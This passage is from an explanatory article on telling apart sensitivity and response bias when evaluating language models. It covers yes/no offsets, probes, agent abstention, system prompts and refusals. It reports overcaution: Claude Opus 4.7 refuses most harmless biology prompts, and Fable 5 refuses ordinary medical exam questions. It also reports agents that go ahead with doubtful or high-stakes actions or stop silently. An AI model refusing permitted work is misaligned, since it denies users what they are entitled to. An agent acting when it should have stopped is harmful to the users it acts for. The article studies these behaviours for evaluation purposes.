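
The reported numbers show an overall shift away from "no", although Temkit describes it as a move toward "no". The study's bias score for a history of mostly "no" answers is the probability of "no" with that history minus the probability without it. The score averaged −0.113, so "no" became less common. The evenly split history, scored the same way, gave −0.101, and the mostly "yes" history raised the probability of "yes" by 0.053. In a separate test of code review, GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of "yes" rose above its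 starting value of 0.13 after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. The evidence that history changes answers is much stronger than the evidence that it pulls them toward "no".

Most of the shift seems to come from seeing earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly split judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, the average shift in code review fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

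Putting several items in one conversation makes versions harder to compare because each version would build up its own history. A small difference in the default answer on early items could change later answers, and the items would no longer be independent observations. Mixing yes and no items prevents long runs of one answer, but when Temkit tried it with three models, their answers still differed from those they gave in fresh conversations. Giving every item its own conversation avoids the problem but requires sending the instructions again each time.

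## Where the default answer sits inside a model

A model may answer yes to every item, even on a balanced test with a fresh conversation for each one. Its hit and false-alarm rates are then both 100%, so its answers don't show whether it can tell the items apart. A tester who has the model's weights can check whether the numbers the model computes just before it answers differ between items whose correct answer is yes and items whose correct answer is no.

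### From hidden state to printed answer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token, and later tokens can draw on the states of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state, *h*, to give every word in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Each word has its own list of weights, *w*, and its logit is the sum of the products of those weights and the numbers in *h*. The logit margin, "yes" minus "no", is therefore:

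*m* = (*w*_yes − *w*_no) · *h*

If the model must choose between the two words and picks the one with the higher score, it answers yes whenever *m* is above zero. If it samples at temperature 1 instead, it answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^−*m*), which is 98% when *m* is 4.

Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 on two items whose correct answer is yes, and 3 and 2 on two whose correct answer is no. Both yes items have higher margins than both no items, so AUC is 1, but all four margins are positive, so the model answers yes every time. Subtracting 3.5 from each margin would make all four answers correct. The bias is a constant added to every margin, which looks from outside like a lower threshold for saying yes, although the cut-off stays at zero.

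### A model that said yes 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case of such an offset. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered yes to all 1,200 problems, so it scored 50%.

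The margins were positive on every item but usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so if the margins were normally distributed, only about two in a million would fall below zero.

A probe is a simple linear classifier, trained here to predict the correct answer from the hidden states of one layer. Tested only on problems whose logical structure was absent from its training set, it reached an AUC of 0.964. Some of this signal had little to do with logic, because a probe given the conclusions without the premises still reached 0.817. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the full one stayed at 0.915. The model had therefore computed something about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

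Choosing a new threshold for the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The threshold was chosen using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated for each structure. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the items are yes items, worked equally well. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71, and an unbiased observer with that d′ would get about 80% right, so the new threshold recovered nearly all the accuracy the margins allowed.

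A tester who saw only the answers would have calculated a d′ of 0 and, with the log-linear correction, a c of about −3.1. When a model gives one answer to everything, a d′ of 0 means the test could not measure sensitivity.

The offset depended heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margins ranked the items. The ranking changed much less between prompts than accuracy did.

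Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the small model's offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Calibrating on a placeholder instead of a real problem raised accuracy to only 55.9%, so testers need to measure the offset on real items.

The base version of the same model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so post-training did not create this offset. The sizes of the two offsets are hard to compare because the base version used a different prompt format. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset.

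The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family lost points for another reason: 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". It scored 84.8% when it wrote its answers freely, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model. When the researchers restricted it to the two words, it scored 94.3%, slightly better than the smaller model's 92.3%.

### Wrong threshold, wrong direction, or nothing there

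Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information.

| Problem | AUC of the margin | AUC of a probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Wrong direction | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states, or further training |
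| Nothing there | Low | About equally low | Neither a threshold nor a probe |

With a wrong direction, the hidden states for yes items and no items differ, but in a way that doesn't affect the scores computed with the weights for "yes" and "no". This problem was minor in the logic test, where the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the smallest model and by only about 0.01 in the two larger ones.

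To check that a probe would not find knowledge on every task, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The small model again answered yes every time. After four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no knowledge to recover. After two or three moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, which suggests that the model had worked out some of the positions but that its margins mostly did not reflect them.

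Margins can also rank items backwards, which no choice of threshold can correct. When the answer options were the arbitrary letters A and B, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options.

The categories are less certain than they look in the table. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and even when a probe finds information, that does not prove the model uses it. The tests covered only artificial problems in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

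### A scale of evidence that does not depend on the model

Measuring a margin needs access to the model's scores, and its units differ between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* introduces FLIPACT, a test that instead calculates the evidence from the question itself. Each question describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The state of the object is a whole number, *v*, with 0 as normal. The tool changes it by *e*, and the evidence for yes is how much closer to normal the tool brings it:

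ΔU = |*v*| − |*v* + *e*|

The correct answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. Many of the questions come in groups of four, in which two tools meet two opposite states:

| | Humidifier (*e* = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (*e* = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (*v* = −2) | Yes (ΔU = +2) | No (ΔU = −3) |
| Dangerously wet room (*v* = +3) | No (ΔU = −2) | Yes (ΔU = +3) |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the rooms need. A model that uses only the tool or only the room to answer gets half the questions right.

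The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer yes. The researchers gave it to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(*a*(ΔU − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function. The slope *a* measures sensitivity, and the criterion is measured by τ, the evidence at which the curve crosses one half. A positive τ means the model answers yes less readily than the rule warrants. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with model size. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion and reasoning switched off, 18 had a positive τ.

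The sign of τ is more reliable than its magnitude. The yes rate depended on whether a tool helped or harmed, but hardly on how much. The median yes rate was 13% at ΔU = −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and only 46% at +3. In nine of the 21 models, the yes rate never reached 50%, so τ came from extrapolating the fitted curve. The value of τ also behaves almost exactly like c divided by d′, and can therefore shift when only sensitivity changes.

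Language models supplied the size and direction of each tool's effect, and no human checked them. A model from another family agreed exactly on only 67% of the sizes. But when the researchers altered the sizes at random at about that rate, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the errors made models look less reluctant.

### Two releases of Mistral-Small

FLIPACT compares two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, labelled 2501 and 2506 after the year and month of release. They have the same number of parameters, but τ was +2.18 for the first and −1.10 for the second. The study reports each release's overall accuracy and its accuracy on "no" items, and the other figures below are derived from those two.

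| | 2501 | 2506 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, τ | +2.18 | −1.10 |
| Accuracy, all items | 61% | 64% |
| Accuracy, no items | 78% | 52% |
| Accuracy, yes items (H) | 44% | 76% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Criterion, c | +0.46 | −0.33 |

The difference in d′ is small enough to be chance, while the difference in c is far too large.

The change in sign is more reliable than the exact values. In a separate run with the same wording, τ for the older release was +3.33, which is outside the range of the evidence scale.

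The researchers also tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, to separate reluctance to act from a preference for the word "no". Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B answered no to most questions in either form. Their preference for "no" was 3 to 4 units of τ, and without it their criteria were within one unit of zero. Seven models, including the older Mistral release, remained reluctant to act under all three reversed wordings.

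The newer Mistral release was not among the 16, so its readiness to approve an action could partly be a preference for the word "yes". But a word preference cannot explain every case of reluctance, because JEV, which returns a probability and writes no text, also had a positive τ (1.35).

### Moving the criterion on purpose

If the criterion and sensitivity are separate properties, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* first tested this with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's hidden state as it runs. The direction came from a classifier trained to predict the model's own yes and no answers to FLIPACT, without using the correct answers. It was then used to steer the model on When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a software tool.

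With steering, the older Mistral release called tools on 55% of items, up from 37%, and its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy dropped by three points because the extra calls included more false alarms than hits. Of the 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward calling tools, but only four of those also passed all the comparisons with random and unrelated directions.

The researchers then built the shift into the weights through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. They trained each of four models to match the answer probabilities of its own steered copy. For comparison, they trained the original models on the correct answers. The table gives *a* and τ on questions held out from training.

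| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (2501) | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Distillation lowered τ in all four models, although the change in Gemma was just short of significance. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them. Because this doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same, the researchers also tested whether they could rule out a change in *a* of more than 0.12. They could for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but the results for Qwen3-8B and Mistral were inconclusive. Mistral's slope fell from 0.59 to 0.42, so a real loss of sensitivity remains possible. The researchers had also chosen steering strengths that kept sensitivity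 roughly stable, so the experiment shows that the criterion can move alone, but not that it usually does.

Results on five other benchmarks for which the researchers had answer probabilities strengthen the case, because they could rule out a change in AUC of more than 0.02 for every distilled model. On one of these benchmarks, relying on d′ would have been misleading. QuestBench tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it, and distillation raised Qwen3-8B's d′ on it by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.012. The two distributions of evidence had different widths, so moving the threshold alone changed d′.

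Much of what the models learned was a preference for "yes", since most of the shift on FLIPACT changed direction when the questions were reversed. To see whether anything else had transferred, the researchers trained two of the models to imitate a copy with a constant added to its score for "yes". On two tests without yes/no answers, these models moved less toward acting than models distilled from steered copies, so some of the shift was a more general readiness to act.

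Training on correct answers raised the slope in all four models, more than doubling it in two, and brought τ close to zero. Part of the fall in τ follows from the steeper slope. If Qwen3-8B's yes rate at ΔU = 0 had stayed the same, the steeper slope would have lowered τ from 2.33 to about 1.0. τ fell to −0.02, so the yes rate at ΔU = 0 must also have risen. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other tests.

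### When post-training changes the order of the items

An offset cannot explain everything post-training does to an answer. Laubrock asked models to judge whether an AI or a human had written a text, measured the margin between the German words for "AI" and "human", and calculated d′ from the margin's AUC, which an offset does not affect. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Averaging over three wordings of the prompt gave a similar drop of 0.29.

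The size of the change varied greatly. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68. On newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B's d′ fell from −0.36 to −1.01, so the post-trained model favoured "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

Probes separated human texts from AI texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did about as well. The information was in the texts and in the models' hidden states, but the models' answers reflected little of it.

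To find where the change had occurred, Laubrock copied hidden states between the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example answers. On the textbook summaries, d′ was +0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned one. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the fine-tuned model's states for the text with those of the base model barely changed d′, which was −0.11. Replacing its states for the question after the text raised d′ to +0.41, almost the base model's level.

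By the middle of the network, then, the two checkpoints differed in how they used the text to answer the question. OLMo 2, the other model Laubrock examined this way, gave the same result at that depth. In Apertus's earlier layers, though, the representation of the text accounted for part of the change. In several of the six families, probes also found less information at the position where the model produces its answer. Post-training therefore left much of the information in place, but not always all of it.

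The effect went the other way for the negated statements about cities and countries. Probes could identify the true statements perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model had a d′ of −0.88, apparently because it ignored the word "not" and answered according to whether the city was in the country. After post-training, its d′ was 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. OLMo 2's d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.10, while OLMo 3's fell to 3.80 from a perfect score in the base model.

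Laubrock then tested whether training examples could set the direction of such changes. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 raised its d′ on newspaper articles to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On chat messages, the model trained with correct labels scored −0.58, worse than the −0.21 with random labels. Features that indicated AI writing in the news texts indicated human writing in the chats, but the model applied them the same way to both. The same training data can thus make a new version more sensitive on one kind of text and less sensitive on another.

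### What happens when the prompt states the base rate

A tester might try to correct a model's default answer by stating how many yes items to expect. Laubrock added a sentence saying that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If a model treated its margin as the logarithm of the odds that a text was AI-written, and combined the stated share with the evidence correctly, every margin should rise by the same amount between the two prompts:

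ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' margins rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average. After post-training, the margins of five of the six models rose by 3.67 to 10.93, far more than the evidence justified, and the size of the rise varied between texts. The rise for the sixth model, OLMo 3 Think, stayed at about 1.2.

Post-trained models also had more widely spread margins. Relative to that spread, the stated share gained influence in most of the models, but by much less than in the raw numbers. The rise also depended on wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it was 5.61 instead of 10.65 when the sentence gave the human share first.

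The same sentence can therefore shift the answers of an old and a new version by very different amounts, and it doesn't always shift them. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts.

### What testers can do with and without the weights

With open weights, a tester can record the margin on every item for both versions and compare their AUCs. If AUC is stable and the margins have shifted, the default answer has changed. If AUC has fallen, a probe can help show whether the information is still in the hidden states. The tester should add up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, as *RBCorr* does for "Yes" with and without a leading space. The tester should also check that the two answers together receive most of the probability. Laubrock excluded cases where they received less than 30% from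 the statistical comparisons, because the margin then describes words that the model would rarely write.

Some commercial services return log-probabilities, which are enough for the margin and AUC but not for a probe. If a service returns only text, a tester can still ask for confidence ratings and calculate AUC from those. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge AI-written chat messages and rate their confidence. None recognized more than 16% of the messages as AI-written under any prompt. Although the yes/no answers of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini looked similarly poor, Claude's confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4-mini's ranked them backwards, with an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34.

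Another option is to ask each question many times with random sampling turned on. If the temperature is fixed and the model answers without reasoning first, the share of yes answers rises with the margin and can rank the items in the same way. This takes many calls, and it fails when the margins are so large that the other answer never appears in the samples. At a margin of 7, a model would answer no about once in 1,100 tries.

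Changing the questions also helps. Huang separated the models' preferences for a word, a position and a verdict using only their written answers. A tester can also add the same balanced set of worked examples to both versions' prompts and compare hits and false alarms. If the new version catches up, it had not lost the ability to do the task, although the examples may have changed more than its threshold. In Laubrock's study, 16 examples improved the ranking of chat messages in 8 of 11 cases. If the new version does not catch up under any prompt, a tester cannot tell from written answers whether the information is gone or the model still represents it but no longer uses it.

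## Newer models that act, abstain or refuse differently

A model working as an agent can book flights, delete files and send payments by calling software tools, but sometimes it should stop and ask the user first. If a new version stops less often than its predecessor, it may be worse at noticing problems, or it may notice them just as well and carry on anyway. The two releases of Mistral-Small differed mainly in how readily they approved a hypothetical action. Newer studies examine what agents do when they can act.

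### Agents that should have stopped

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in one detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, for example because a booking request asks for both the same cabin class and a different one. Language models generated the tasks, and three annotators each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be well designed.

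A program checked whether the agent had carried out the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its final message declined, asked a question or pointed out the problem. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled both tasks in a pair correctly 59.5% and 59.4% of the time. Gemini did better on tasks the agent should have completed (90.5% against 76.5%), and Opus on tasks where it should have stopped (79.0% against 65.4%).

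Liu and colleagues also calculated d′ and c from the judge's verdicts, with abstaining as the "yes" answer. A hit is an abstention on a task that called for one, and a false alarm is an abstention on a task the agent should have done. A positive c therefore means the model leans toward acting. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, acting is the "yes" answer, so a positive c means the model leans toward abstaining. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

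Anyone who has d′ and c can work back to the two rates:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

The last two rows of the table come from these formulas.

| | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.78 |
| Criterion, c | +0.49 | +0.76 | +0.13 | +0.47 |
| Abstained when it should have | 56% | 46% | 71% | 66% |
| Abstained when it should have acted | 13% | 8% | 21% | 9% |

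DeepSeek's newer version scored ten points lower on the tasks that called for stopping and about five points higher on the others, so a test with only one kind of task would show only a decline or only an improvement. Sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same in both versions, while the response criterion (c) rose by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.41). Each d′ is uncertain by about 0.25 either way, so sensitivity may still have changed modestly.

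The one-sided test is even more misleading for GPT-5.5, which stopped less often than GPT-5.4 when it should have but had a higher d′. Across 263 pairs, GPT-5.5 made about 13 fewer correct stops and about 32 fewer needless ones. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both stopped on about 66% of the tasks where they should have, so a one-sided test would rank them equal. But GPT-5.1 stopped needlessly on 21% of the other tasks, and its d′ was only 1.21.

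Liu and colleagues describe a similar rise in d′ across "generations" of Claude, from 1.46 for Haiku 4.5 to 1.63 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.73 for Opus 4.7. These models belong to different product tiers, so the rise could reflect the tier rather than the release date. The same applies to the comparison between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Where DeepSeek's behaviour changed

Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's result would be expected if training had rewarded action, rather than being a sign of worse judgement. The overall figures fit that explanation, but the results for different kinds of problem complicate it. The table shows how often each version abstained correctly, counting only pairs in which it had completed the matching task.

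| Reason to stop | V3.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 67% | 56% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 59% | 50% |
| Contradictory instructions | 37% | 22% |
| High-stakes action | 39% | 10% |
| No suitable tool | 86% | 57% |
| A necessary tool fails | 31% | 46% |
| Conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Risk discovered during the work | 55% | 62% |

An agent can spot the first five problems from the request or the list of tools before it starts work, but the last three emerge only during the work. V4 Pro did worse on each of the first five and better on each of the last three. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

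V4 Pro seems to have become much more willing to start a doubtful task, but no less willing to stop when a tool result reveals a problem. A uniformly higher threshold for abstaining would have reduced abstentions in both situations. A developer who read only the pooled d′ and c would miss this difference, and might add a general warning to the prompt when the agent mostly needs to check requests before it begins.

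### Restoring caution with a sentence

Liu and colleagues also tried to make three of the models more cautious by adding one of two clauses to the instructions for every task. The mild clause, a single sentence, allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if something important was unclear. The strong clause required the agent to check for contradictions, missing details and unsuitable tools, and to refuse if any check failed.

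| Model and clause | Both tasks right | d′ | c | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 40.1% | 1.49 | +0.85 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mild | 55.6% | 1.72 | +0.42 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strong | 62.9% | 1.90 | +0.24 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 36.9% | 1.32 | +0.76 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 47.8% | 1.35 | +0.38 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strong | 58.2% | 1.80 | +0.40 | 9.5% |
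| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 59.1% | 1.73 | +0.01 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 55.5% | 1.79 | −0.34 | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 51.2% | 1.77 | −0.65 | 40.7% |

With the mild clause, V4 Pro became slightly more cautious than V3.2, and its d′ hardly changed. A company that switched from V3.2 and wanted the old caution back could therefore recover most of it by adding one sentence, but it would also get about as many needless stops as before.

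The same clauses made Opus worse on the paired score. Opus already had a neutral criterion, so the extra caution mostly produced more needless stops. A company that reuses its old prompt with a new version can have the same problem if the new version has a different default.

The strong clause raised d′ for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, so it did more than shift their thresholds. But its writers knew the eight kinds of problem in the benchmark and instructed the agent to look for most of them. A deployer who didn't know what would go wrong might gain less.

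### Reruns, silent stops and agent software

In the main results, each model attempted each task once, but Liu and colleagues ran the whole set three times for two models. Among the tasks that called for stopping, the result changed between runs on 16% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for Kimi K2.5. The overall paired scores moved by only 2.5 and 3.3 points, so they are much more reliable than the result on any one task.

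The definition of abstaining affects some models' scores more than others. An agent that stopped without explaining why was marked as failing the task, because the user would not know what had happened. Kimi K2.5 did this so often that its score on tasks calling for abstention would rise from 52% to 91% if silent stops counted as correct. Under that definition, the score would still fall between the two DeepSeek versions, from 70% to 63% instead of from 53% to 43%.

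GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the tested models. The judge's prompt also stated whether the agent should have acted or abstained, with a warning that this label might be wrong. A judge that relied on the label would inflate every model's d′. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human annotators' majority verdict on 97% of 277 responses, which reduces this concern.

Comparisons between providers are also difficult because Liu and colleagues ran most providers' models in different agent software. When they moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's software to OpenClaw, an open alternative, its accuracy rose from 79% to 92% on tasks that called for stopping and fell from 76% to 70% on the other tasks. They also changed the hosting service, so the software may not be the only cause. Both DeepSeek versions ran in OpenClaw, but through different hosting services.

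### The same weights under different system prompts

Most products built on a language model begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how these instructions affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority in vague, explicit and very explicit forms, and the very explicit forms also included instructions for uncertain cases.

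Thirteen models received the same requests under prompts that emphasized answering and prompts that emphasized refusing. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower criterion c means that the model refuses more readily. Average c was 0.553 when the prompts emphasized answering and 0.302 when they emphasized refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c in the second case.

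Gupta and Tanwisuth compared effects on the criterion (c) and sensitivity (d′) using partial η², the variation due to one factor as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation. The prompt's priority had a partial η² of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′, while its explicitness had 0.188 for c and 0.014 for d′. Differences between models had much larger effects, at 0.942 for c and 0.914 for d′.

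At the study's average d′ of about 2.37, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. This change in c is about as large as the one between the two DeepSeek versions, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A company can rewrite its system prompt at any time, often without users seeing the change, so its product may start to refuse more or less often while the weights and model ID stay the same.

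This conclusion rests mainly on the ten open models, which received 850 requests under each prompt. To save money, the researchers used only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 28 requests shared by all the models included only eight unsafe ones, too few to rank the three proprietary models by d′. Excluding those three gave the same pattern, with a partial η² for the prompt's priority of 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′.

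The method also treats everything except a refusal as one category. If a model responds to an unsafe request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative, that counts as a miss. About a third of all responses were clarifications, so a model could look more permissive because it had started asking questions. The small model that classified the responses also labeled only 5 of them as safe alternatives out of the 27 that a human rater had labeled that way.

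### When every dangerous request gets a refusal

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave two generations of models the same harmful prompts and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often. They used no harmless prompts, so the cause of the change is unclear, as it was with the 500 primes.

A test with only dangerous requests can also miss a large change in how often a model refuses harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures refusals on biological research prompts at three levels of risk. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused 100% of the riskiest prompts, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 32.9% for Opus 4.6 to 76.6% for Opus 4.7.

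The 100% hit rate makes d′ hard to measure. If Opus 4.6's true rate were 99.9%, a lower threshold for refusing could push it above 99.99%, and no ordinary test would detect the difference. The borderline prompts are more useful because the model didn't refuse all of them. Borderline refusals rose from 91.5% to 96.2%, but in the equal-width model, a threshold change large enough to explain the change in refusals of harmless prompts would have raised them to 99.4%. Opus 4.7 may therefore also separate harmless from borderline prompts less well, unless the borderline prompts vary more than the harmless ones in how risky they look.

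### Predicting one's own refusals

A change in response criterion can also raise a score. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted correctly 93.0% of the time, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, 95.7%. Gondil suggests that newer models develop clearer internal representations of their safety policies.

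However, sensitivity did not rise. It was 3.51 for Sonnet 4 and 3.25 for Sonnet 4.5, while c moved from −0.42 to +0.33. A negative c means the model predicts refusal too readily. These values imply that Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal in about 9% of the cases where it went on to help, and Sonnet 4.5 in about 3%. They also imply that Sonnet 4 missed about 1% of its actual refusals and Sonnet 4.5 about 10%. The models refused only about a quarter of the time, so the drop in false alarms raised accuracy more than the extra misses lowered it.

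The drop in d′ is not good evidence of a decline either. Sonnet 4 missed only three of its refusals, and with six misses its d′ would have matched Sonnet 4.5's 3.25. Each version was also predicting its own behaviour, so the same request could be a yes item for one and a no item for the other. Sonnet 4.5 did state its confidence more accurately, which is a real improvement that d′ does not measure.

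### A medical score that fell because of refusals

In the studies above, refusing or stopping was one of the two answers being tested, but on an ordinary question a refusal is a third outcome, neither right nor wrong. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Fable 5, after its release in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.

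In PubMedQA, one of their tests, the model answers questions with yes, no or maybe, using the abstract of a medical paper. Fable 5 got 65.0% of the 1,000 questions right, nearly 12 points below Opus 4.6. But it refused 200 of them, and it got 81.3% of the 800 it answered right. The table also includes MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedXpertQA, which covers specialist knowledge.

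| | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,273 | 1,000 | 2,450 |
| Fable 5, share refused | 17.4% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Fable 5, refusals counted as wrong | 79.7% | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Fable 5, refusals left out | 96.6% | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| Fable 5, refusals counted as right | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 76.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | 75.2% | 52.7% |
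| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 71.7% | 54.6% |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in these tests.

The refusals may not have come from the model. On MedXpertQA, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text, and the other 39 contained medical reasoning that the service had blocked. Anthropic says a filter for dangerous biology and chemistry passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but the service labelled every refused request as Fable 5's. Many of the questions were ordinary exam material, and Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine what triggered the refusals. If a separate filter was responsible, adjusting it could change the score without retraining the model.

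### Why leaving out refusals is not neutral

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on the questions it answers. They compare its accuracy on those questions with the other models' accuracy on all the questions, which is fair only if the questions Fable 5 refused were about as hard as the rest.

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the 50 easy questions on a test and 55% of the 50 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If a new version with the same knowledge refuses 20 of the hard questions, its accuracy on the 80 it answers rises to 80%. If it refuses 20 of the easy ones instead, its accuracy falls to 70%.

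Fable 5's refusals were not a random sample. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions it refused came from the first step of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. The refused questions don't seem to have been unusually hard, though. The other three models all correctly answered the same 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 answered only 36 of the 258 wrongly, so at least 179 of the 222 it refused were among those 215.

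A tester can avoid guessing about the refused questions by reporting bounds. The lowest possible accuracy counts every refusal as wrong, and the highest counts every refusal as right. With *k* correct answers and *r* refusals among *n* questions, the bounds are:

*k*/*n* and (*k* + *r*)/*n*

On PubMedQA, the bounds on Fable 5's score are 65% and 85%. The other three models score between them, so we can't tell from the bounds which model knows more. On MedXpertQA, Fable 5's lower bound of 57.7% is above the best other score, GPT-5's 54.6%, so Fable 5 led on that test however one treats its refusals.

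The fairest comparison scores every model only on the questions that all of them answered. In the published PubMedQA totals, Opus 4.6 got 766 questions right and Fable 5 got 650, a difference of 116. If Opus 4.6 correctly answered more than 116 (58%) of the 200 questions that Fable 5 refused, it got fewer than 650 of the other 800 right, and Fable 5 was ahead on those. Opus 4.6 scored 76.6% overall, so Fable 5 was probably ahead.

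The MedQA result is much closer. GPT-5 got about 207 more questions right than Fable 5, which refused 222. Fable 5 was therefore ahead on the questions it answered only if GPT-5 got more than about 207 (93%) of those 222 right. GPT-5's overall accuracy was 96.0%, so any advantage for Fable 5 would probably be a handful of questions, and each model was asked each question only once.

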